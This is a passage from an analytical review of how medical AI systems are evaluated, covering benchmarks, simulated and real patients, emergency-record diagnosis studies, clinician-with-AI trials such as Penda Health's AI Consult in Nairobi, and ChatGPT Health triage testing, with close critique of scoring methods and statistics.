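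The models generally beat the doctors on the multiple-choice questions, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 82.7. When they had to write a diagnosis and treatment plan from a patient's record, DeepSeek-R1 was about level with the least experienced doctors and the other models did worse. The models fell furthest behind the doctors in history-taking, where the best model tested, o1-preview, scored 55.2 out of 100, below doctors with less than five years' experience. The researchers left DeepSeek-R1 out of this test because it followed the instructions so poorly. In one case of abdominal pain, o1-preview asked about vomiting and fever but did not properly explore how bad the pain was, whether it spread, or what brought it on and relieved it. Those answers help a doctor tell appendicitis from an inflamed gallbladder.

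The doctors' advantage depends partly on the test's rules. The simulated patient volunteered nothing, and the interview ended after ten rounds of questions. The marking scheme gave credit for 13 topics, from the onset of the illness to family history, so a model that asked about one topic per round could cover at most ten. The scheme also follows the standard form of a medical history, which doctors learn as students and which nobody had asked the models to follow in such detail. Each experience group had only two doctors, so different recruits could change the result.

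The AMIE and general-practice results are compatible. Google had trained AMIE for consultations using simulated dialogues, whereas Li and colleagues used ordinary models with a standard prompt. The comparison suggests that a clinic needs evidence about the product it would install, including the prompt, rather than about whether language models in general can take a history.

Actors are expensive, and Li and colleagues needed practising doctors to mark every conversation. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) used no people in the conversations or the marking. Language models played 366 invented patients in 7,097 conversations with nine models acting as the doctor, and Gemini 2.5 models marked the results on up to 105 measures.

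Each simulated patient has memories drawn from an invented medical record and running scores for 27 emotions, which affect what it discloses. Fajardo and colleagues report that these patients showed confusion at unexplained jargon and resisted intrusive questions from a doctor who had not built rapport. This deals with a common fault in earlier simulations, in which the patient was too cooperative or revealed the key fact too soon.

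GPT-5, one of the strongest models, averaged between 60% and 70% on core medical competence and on patient safety and care. The researchers consider this far below the standard for safe use. But they calculated the percentages from marks of 1 to 4, with 1 converted to 0% and 4 to 100%. A 3, which they treat as competent, becomes 67%. GPT-5's average is therefore close to competent on their scale, though a model with that average can still have dangerous gaps. GPT-5 and the other OpenAI models scored 20% or less on managing their questions, keeping replies concise and admitting the limits of a test result.

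All nine models did badly on differential diagnosis, which seems to support Rao and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 7,097 conversations. Only 24 of the 366 patients came for a diagnosis, 12 with anxiety and 12 with depression. The rest wanted things like screening or advice on medication. If the judges marked differential diagnosis mainly in the diagnostic visits, the finding mainly concerns two psychiatric conditions.

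Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked how well the Gemini judges agree with doctors on these measures. One of the nine models being judged was also a Gemini model. The models that play the patient, play the doctor and mark the conversation may also share blind spots, since all three were trained on similar text. If none of them has learned that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, the conversation will go smoothly and the judge will give it a good mark.

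A program that plays a patient has no body, so a doctor can't see grey skin, smell alcohol or press a tender spot. It also starts from a record in which someone has already put the illness into words. A real patient may say "I've been funny since Tuesday", and the doctor may need several questions to establish that he means dizzy. Or he may not mention his chest pain because he thinks it is a pulled muscle. The program can imitate this only if its designer thought of it. A simulated patient also can't be harmed by following bad advice or ignore good advice after the consultation. In one trial, results from simulated patients did not predict how real users fared with the same models.

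### Records of real patients

Real records contain some of the disorder that case writers remove. In a study published in *Science* on April 30, 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians suggested diagnoses at three stages: on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; after the emergency doctor's assessment; and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

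At the first stage, o1 named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the doctors, according to epocrates. These percentages correspond to 51, 42 and 38 patients. An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported results at all three stages for a slightly larger set of 79 cases.

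| Stage (79 cases, earlier version) | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

This is strong evidence that o1 can reason from emergency notes to a diagnosis. The records were private, so o1 is very unlikely to have memorized them. It had no answer options to compare, which rules out the cues that helped GPT-5 in the image quizzes. The doctors worked from the same information, and the two doctors and two models (o1 and GPT-4o) could each give at most five diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists, which the researchers had put into the same format to hide who wrote them.

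The blinding mostly worked. The graders also guessed whether each list came from a person or a model, and they chose "can't tell" about 84% of the time. One grader chose "can't tell" for 83.5% of the lists and guessed correctly for 14.8%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, he was right about nine times in ten when he did guess. Even so, too few lists were recognizable to explain o1's lead at the first stage.

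As the table shows, o1 did worse with less information, which is consistent with Rao and colleagues' finding that models are weakest at the start of a case. Its lead over the doctors was still generally widest at that point, because their accuracy fell further. Rao and colleagues had no doctors for comparison. They also failed a model for missing or adding any condition, whereas Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit to a list that contained the right diagnosis, whatever else was on it.

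That more generous rule doesn't penalize a system for including four wrong diagnoses in its list of five, but in an emergency department each one may lead to a scan, a delay or a frightened patient. A system could also improve its score by choosing its five guesses to cover as many common diseases as possible, without getting better at deciding which one the patient has.

The records also contain a good deal of other people's work. Even at the first stage, they included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis, and by admission they included the hospital doctors' own assessment and plan. Someone had already examined the patient and decided what was worth writing down. The comparison with the two doctors is still fair because they read the same notes as o1. But it only tests how well they and o1 interpret notes, since none of them had to notice anything in a patient.

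The choice of patients and doctors also limits the result. All the patients were sick enough to be admitted, so the study couldn't measure how often o1 would raise a false alarm about someone who could safely go home. The two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study doesn't analyze where, or for whom, o1 fails. An average over 76 patients at one elite hospital would not show whether its errors are concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English.

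Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told the American broadcaster NPR that the technology "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*. This is fair for written data, but o1 was given no scans or breathing sounds, made no decision that anyone acted on, and received the data only after the patients' care had ended. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, told Science Media Centre that a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same as better care. In Kane's terms, the study strengthens the link from a test to similar problems in real patients, but does not settle whether a clinic should use the system.

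The "67.1% at triage" is also easy to misread, because o1 wasn't asked to triage patients, which means deciding how urgently they need care. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions often depend more on urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next than on the exact diagnosis.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested the urgency decision on 39,375 past cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Emergency doctors had rated each patient on a five-level scale on arrival. The best two of seven models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same rating as the doctors in 61.7% of cases. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily, was about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because the doctors' ratings served as the right answers, the test could not show a model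 outperforming them, and some of the errors attributed to the models may have been the doctors' mistakes. Brodeur and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the true diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits.

#### The rest of the Science study

The emergency records were one of six experiments. In the other five, o1-preview, an early version of o1, worked on written cases. It listed the right diagnosis for 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and put it first in 52%. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. That difference is small enough to be chance, so memorization probably explains little of the result.

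The earlier version claims "superhuman performance in every experiment", which its figures don't support. On six diagnostic cases that had never been published, o1-preview's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using their usual resources, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model also wasn't significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. The title in *Science* no longer includes the word "superhuman".

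The model's largest lead was on five patient-management cases, where it scored 86% and doctors using their usual resources scored 34%. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the *Science* paper, argues that this gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. A marking scheme that awards a point for each relevant item favours whoever writes the most, and a model can write two pages about a case in seconds. A doctor may leave out obvious steps because colleagues wouldn't need to be told about them.

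A similar doubt applies to the scale for written reasoning, on which o1-preview got full marks for 78 of 80 answers and attending physicians for 28 of 80. The scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning. Good documentation is useful in itself, but a doctor can reason well and document it poorly.

### Covering many tasks, and who does the marking

Diagnosis is a small part of medical work, and two large projects are meant to cover more of it. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 written conversations for a model to continue. According to Gong and colleagues, 262 doctors from 26 specialties developed the marking criteria, which vary by conversation. A reply might gain points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose points for giving a wrong dose.

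MedHELM is a collection of benchmarks that a Stanford-led team released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The team worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks, from supporting clinical decisions to writing notes and handling administration, and the preprint uses 35 benchmarks to cover them. This breadth mainly strengthens an early link in Kane's chain, the claim that the test fairly samples the work. A hospital that wants a model to write discharge letters can look at the results for that task and ignore the diagnostic puzzles.

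Both projects use language models to mark huge numbers of free-text answers. In HealthBench, doctors set the criteria for a good reply, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks whether each reply meets them. For open-ended tasks, MedHELM uses a jury of several models. The team compared the jury's marks with clinicians' ratings and found an agreement of 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the 0.43 between clinicians.

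The jury is therefore about as good a stand-in for a clinician as another clinician, which is a reasonable defence of the method. But 0.43 is low, and if clinicians often disagree about whether an answer is good, a difference of two or three points between models may mean very little, whoever does the marking. A jury can also agree with clinicians on average and still have a consistent bias, such as preferring long replies, that always favours the same models.

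HealthBench is also limited as a test of conversation. The earlier part of each exchange is fixed, so a model can't steer it by asking a better question at the start. Li and colleagues' simulated patients, despite their faults, are a better test of whether a model can take a history.

### Whether the percentages can be compared

Gong and colleagues reviewed 39 benchmarks and contrast scores of 84–90% on licensing-style exams with 45–69% on tests of practice. They call this a "knowledge-practice gap" and conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. Their conclusion is probably right given the earlier evidence, but the two score ranges can't establish it.

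Gong and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, because the benchmarks used such different measures. That is also a reason not to subtract one range from the other. The practice figures include three quite different percentages:

| Benchmark | Score | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| DiagnosisArena | 45.8% | Journal cases diagnosed correctly |
| HealthBench | 60% | Available points earned for written replies |
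| MedAgentBench | 69.7% | Tasks completed in a simulated record system |

A reply on HealthBench can lose points for leaving out a useful detail, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the replies were safe or that 40% were dangerous. On MedAgentBench, by contrast, a failed task may mean that the system ordered nothing or ordered the wrong thing.

The tests also differ in difficulty. A licensing exam has to be one that most competent graduates can pass. Medical journals publish cases because they are unusual or instructive, and many practising doctors would miss the diagnosis. A model could therefore score 87% on the exam and 46% on the journal cases even if it were equally good at recalling facts and diagnosing patients.

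Doctors' scores on the same test would help, and they can be surprisingly low. The doctors in Brodeur and colleagues' management cases scored 34% with their usual resources, and the two who read the emergency records found the diagnosis on arrival in about half the patients. The 34% is below the models' 45–69%, but hardly anyone would conclude that practising doctors are less ready for clinical work than the software, and a low percentage for a model calls for the same caution.

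Keeping the cases the same and changing only the format is a better way to measure the gap. Gong and colleagues cite a study that did this, in which accuracy fell from 82% when models read a complete vignette to 62.7% when they had to get the facts through conversation. That 19-point drop is a fair estimate of how much accuracy those models lost by having to ask questions, at least with a simulated patient who was willing to answer, because most of it can't be due to harder diseases or a different marking scheme.

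## What happens when patients and doctors use the system

A model's answer usually can't help a patient until someone acts on it. That person chooses what to tell the model and how much of its reply to believe. An evaluator can therefore measure the competence of the model alone, a person using the model, or a whole service, such as a clinic with its staff, software and training.

Good results for the model alone don't show how well it will work when patients or doctors use it. A model may recognize a blood clot in the lung from a full description, but a woman at home may never mention her swollen calf, or may read the warning about a clot and decide that she has pulled a muscle. If she goes to a clinic instead, the doctor may be good at using the model and still miss the clot because the software shows its warning after she has left.

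### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared how models performed alone with how people performed when using them. They recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each up to two of ten scenarios. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema.

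Participants chose one of five courses of action, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right one for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain the scenario, and a participant got credit for naming any condition on their combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the British National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

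Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in less than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right step about as often as the chatbot users but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

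The 94.9% figure overstates how prepared the models were for this job. For someone at home with a headache, whether to call an ambulance matters more than the name of the disease, and the models alone got the ambulance question wrong more than four times in ten. Participants in all four groups also tended to choose less urgent care than they needed.

#### Where the skill was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for mentions of relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the chatbot named one and how much afterwards.

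| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right step from the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers even less often, by at least another 34 points. The larger drop therefore came between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers.

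Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in 9 of those the participant never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

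The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a single detail that wasn't central to the case, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

In one example from Bean and colleagues, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages, but GPT-4o was right to treat the sudden headache as more urgent. Its mistake was to tell the other person to lie down without asking how the headache had started.

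#### Tests that did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have revealed the problem. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

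The researchers also replaced the participants with simulations run by GPT-4o. The simulated participants did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right step in 57.3%. Their results also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right step or none did.

A regression slope measures how well the simulated results predicted the human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated participants did ten points better on one scenario than another, people did too. For choosing the right step, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no useful indication of which scenarios people would find hard. Each slope rests on only ten scenarios, so a weak relationship is still possible,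 but a developer couldn't rely on the simulation to decide whether a chatbot was ready for the public.

#### Old models and pretend patients

All three models were available by the summer of 2024, and newer ones may do better with users. A model that asks more questions could recover some of the information participants left out. It is less clear that a more knowledgeable model would help people choose between its suggestions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

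The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to play patients. A patient in real pain would probably take more care over the conversation, and could answer questions that the scenario didn't cover. But the scenario had already put the symptoms into words, which a real patient would have to do. The control group was pretending too, so pretending doesn't easily explain why that group did better at naming conditions.

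In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. These claims go further than their results, because the control group was better than the chatbot users at naming conditions but no better at deciding where to go for help. The trial also can't show how people would do with the chatbots available in 2026.

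### A conversational system with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) studied how patients with real symptoms used AMIE, the Google system that had outscored doctors in consultations with actors. They asked 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic to chat with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners received the conversation before they saw the patient. Another doctor watched each chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk.

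The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke to the patient in three cases. One doctor asked more questions to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected an error in which AMIE treated a past operation as still to come. The first two cases suggest that AMIE's questions and advice may not always have been enough for a patient at home with no supervisor. A hundred patients are also too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a hundred (0.97¹⁰⁰).

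Eight weeks later, three doctors read the medical records of the 98 patients who kept their appointments and decided on each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis for 90% of the patients, and had put it among its first three suggestions for 75%. These results are impressive for a system built on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models without extra training on medical data.

In Bean and colleagues' trial, the closer comparison for these figures is the 66–73% of conversations in which a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. The trial's 34.5% figure is not comparable because it depended on what the user concluded. AMIE was designed to list gaps in the patient's history and ask about them, which may have helped, but the patients and scoring in the two studies were too different to be sure.

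The diagnoses weren't fully independent of AMIE either, because the clinic's staff had been sent its suggestions before the appointment. Many urgent complaints clear up by themselves, and in those cases the final diagnosis was what the clinician had thought at the time. If AMIE suggested a viral infection and the clinician agreed, the clinician would record a viral infection and AMIE would be counted as correct, even if both were wrong. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material, so it can't have influenced every diagnosis.

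Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's staff, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the staff's plans as more practical and better value for money.

The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, and patients had to know English and have access to a computer. The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE improved anyone's health.

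### Doctors with a model

Doctors should find it easier than the public to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Two early trials by Goh and colleagues, published in 2024 and 2025, tested whether GPT-4 improved doctors' work on written cases. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists the scores from both trials and from a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, who used a specially trained Google model.

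From these scores, one can calculate how much of the model's lead the doctors gained by using it:

share of the lead gained = (doctors with the model − doctors alone) ÷ (model alone − doctors alone)

| Study | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the lead gained (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis, 6 cases, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
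| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Managing patients, 5 cases, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis, 302 journal cases, 20 doctors | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

In the first trial, the doctors could consult a system that scored 18 points higher than they did, but they gained only two points. In the second, doctors using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

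The type of task may explain part of the difference. A doctor has to give up her own diagnosis to benefit from a better one, while she can simply add a sensible follow-up test to her existing treatment plan. But the trials used different doctors and only a handful of cases, so the exact shares could easily change if the trials were repeated.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these trials are weak evidence of how today's models would do. But they showed early on that a hospital can't use a model's own score to predict how well its doctors will do with it.

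### Fewer errors on record

Some of the best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit. When an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert appears on the screen, and the officer has to acknowledge it but can keep her original decision.

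*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Penda had randomly chosen which officers in each clinic would get the tool. A panel of 108 doctors then reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing whether the officer had used it.

The reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the records of officers with the tool. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per 100 visits and treatment errors from about 57 to 49. Even with the tool, nearly half of the treatment plans contained an error by the reviewers' standards.

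Some of the improvement may have been in the officers' notes rather than their care. AI Consult encourages officers to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study those with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. The reviewers never saw the patients, so an officer who had always asked about allergies but only now wrote it down would appear to have improved. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors in history-taking and examination, where fuller notes are most likely to have this effect. The reviewers also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which fuller notes can't easily explain.

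The reviewers often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

#### The same model in a better-run service

Penda had first given officers a month to get used to AI Consult. In that month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Penda noticed that officers often left the problem behind a red alert unresolved. It asked respected colleagues to coach them and showed each officer how often she left these problems unresolved compared with her peers. Over the next seven weeks, treatment errors were 12.7% lower with the tool.

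The model was GPT-4o throughout, so the larger effect must have come from something else. Coaching probably contributed, but Penda had also adjusted the model's instructions and fixed a fault that delayed the alerts. A hospital that bought the same model without doing this work might get the smaller effect.

Two deaths during the study show how a correct warning can fail to help. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer who didn't have the tool. AI Consult was running in the background and had produced several red alerts, but nobody at the clinic could see them. The other patient who died was an infant with a fever and low oxygen levels. The officer in that case had the tool, and it recommended oxygen. But this was early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

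### Whether patients did better

The 2025 study didn't show that fewer errors in the notes led to healthier patients. When Penda phoned patients about a week after their visit, 3.8% of those who had seen an officer with AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients.

Patients' behavior after a visit can also be a misleading measure of its quality. Patients whose medication the reviewers thought was inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medication the reviewers thought was appropriate (12.3%). Perhaps a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold is satisfied if she gets them and otherwise tries another clinic.

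*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at the same clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and 103 clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers who did not know whether a patient's officer had AI Consult phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases were treatment failures, which included patients who came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care, had a missed diagnosis or died.

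Before the results were in, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's leaders, said in GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* that the trial's question was about patient outcomes and that he didn't know the answer yet. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial randomized officers, not patients, so some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, and another contributed 90 and 585. The adjustment allows for the possibility that some clinics see sicker patients.

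The trial therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was a large improvement to expect from software that checks notes. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

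The panel reviewed 2,000 of the records and again preferred the officers with AI Consult. Their odds of a better rating were 74% higher for diagnosis and 71% higher for treatment plans. But the trial found no significant improvement in any of the specific treatment decisions it measured, including whether patients with a fever got antibiotics correctly and whether people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Some of the groups were small, so the trial may have missed real improvements.

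The title of the University of Birmingham's statement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reflects the record review but not the main outcome. The statement does say that the results should help set realistic expectations, and that they still need to be tested in richer countries, where care is already of a high standard.

Officers often didn't follow the advice. The panel judged 91.8% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial gave officers no extra incentives to use the tool, so its results may be closer to those in an ordinary clinic.

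### Competence and usefulness

Michigan Public (2026) reported in July on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited AI Consult, which was checking her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool was useful to Njeri and probably to the child, but it processes notes and can't detect heart sounds, so finding the defect depended on her competence as well as the tool's.

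Hopkins and Cornelisse, who commented on the *Science* study of emergency patients, proposed comparing AI alone, clinicians alone and clinicians with AI. This design separates the two questions that Njeri's case combines. Comparing clinicians with and without AI shows whether the tool is useful to them, and testing AI alone shows whether it can do the task itself. If AI alone did best and clinicians gained nothing from it, as nearly happened in the first Goh trial, the hospital should look at how clinicians use the tool before blaming the model.

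It would rarely be ethical to test an AI system by leaving real patients to it alone. As a partial substitute, Penda ran AI Consult silently for the officers who didn't have it and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The model depended on what the officer had written, so this tests how well it checks notes rather than how well it would treat a patient.

Korom and colleagues used the alerts from both groups to see whether the model could recognize poor care. The table gives the share of records in which the reviewing doctors found an error, grouped by the last signal the model gave for that part of the visit.

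| Part of the visit | Last signal green | Last signal yellow | Last signal red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |
| Choice of tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were about twice as common after a red signal as after a green one. The model therefore had some real skill at spotting these errors, though a green signal was far from a guarantee that there were none. For the choice of tests, the colour was almost useless as a guide to whether the officer had made an error. Officers with AI Consult nevertheless made 10% fewer errors in choosing tests, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

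The tool may be useful without being competent. An alert can make an officer reconsider even if it doesn't identify the real problem. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. Researchers could test this explanation by giving some officers alerts at random moments. If their errors fell as much as they do with the real alerts, the benefit would come from the interruption, and a clinic could get it from a much simpler program.

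When patients benefit from a tool, that is good evidence that it is worth using in that setting, but weaker evidence that the model is competent, because staff may be catching its mistakes.

A tool can also be useful in ways that don't show up in patients' health. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, while running the model cost about 4 cents. The 4 cents doesn't include the cost of building and maintaining the system, and lower spending isn't evidence of better diagnosis, but a clinic with little money might reasonably care about the difference.

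A competent model can also fail to produce a measurable benefit. About 98% of the patients in the Kenyan trial avoided treatment failure without AI Consult, so even a perfect tool could have prevented treatment failure in only about 2% of patients.

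## When a test misses a skill that is there

A competent system can also fail a test. Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes tells a chatbot that she is thirsty and feels sick. She may have diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids called ketones in the blood, which needs hospital treatment. The chatbot tells her to see a doctor today, check her glucose and ketones now, and go to the emergency department if they are high or she can't check them. This is reasonable first advice, but an examiner who must assign it one of four levels of urgency may record a missed emergency.

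Tests can understate a system's ability in at least five ways:

- The answer format may leave no room for a good answer, such as advice that depends on a glucose reading.
- The system may have no chance to ask questions, even when asking them is part of the skill.
- Researchers may switch off tools, such as web search, that the system would have in a clinic.
- The scoring may punish caution, as when GPT-4o lost marks for declining to interpret missing images.
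- The answer key may be wrong, or may accept only one answer where good doctors disagree.

Failing a test is strong evidence of incompetence only if competent systems rarely fail it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 50% chance of being competent before it takes a triage test, and that 80% of incompetent systems fail the test. If 5% of competent systems also fail, a system that fails has about a 6% chance of being competent. If a poor format makes 40% of competent systems fail, that chance is 33%.

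### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers health questions from the public, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team from Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

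The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with findings such as laboratory results and vital signs and one with only symptoms and history. It ran each of these 60 vignettes 16 times, which gave 960 responses. The runs varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. The researchers told it to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three doctors set the answer key using clinical guidelines, and half the vignettes had two acceptable answers.

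On vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases. It was right in 48% of responses to emergencies and 35% of responses to problems that patients could monitor at home, compared with 93% and 77% for the two levels in between. Most of the mistakes on the mildest problems came from vignettes without objective findings, where it recommended more care than necessary 95% of the time. Some of these recommendations may have been sensible caution, since the system couldn't ask another question, but all of them were scored as errors.

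The 52% under-triage rate is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. After reviewers questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of these responses right. Adding them to the original emergencies would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, though the team ran them more than two weeks later, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

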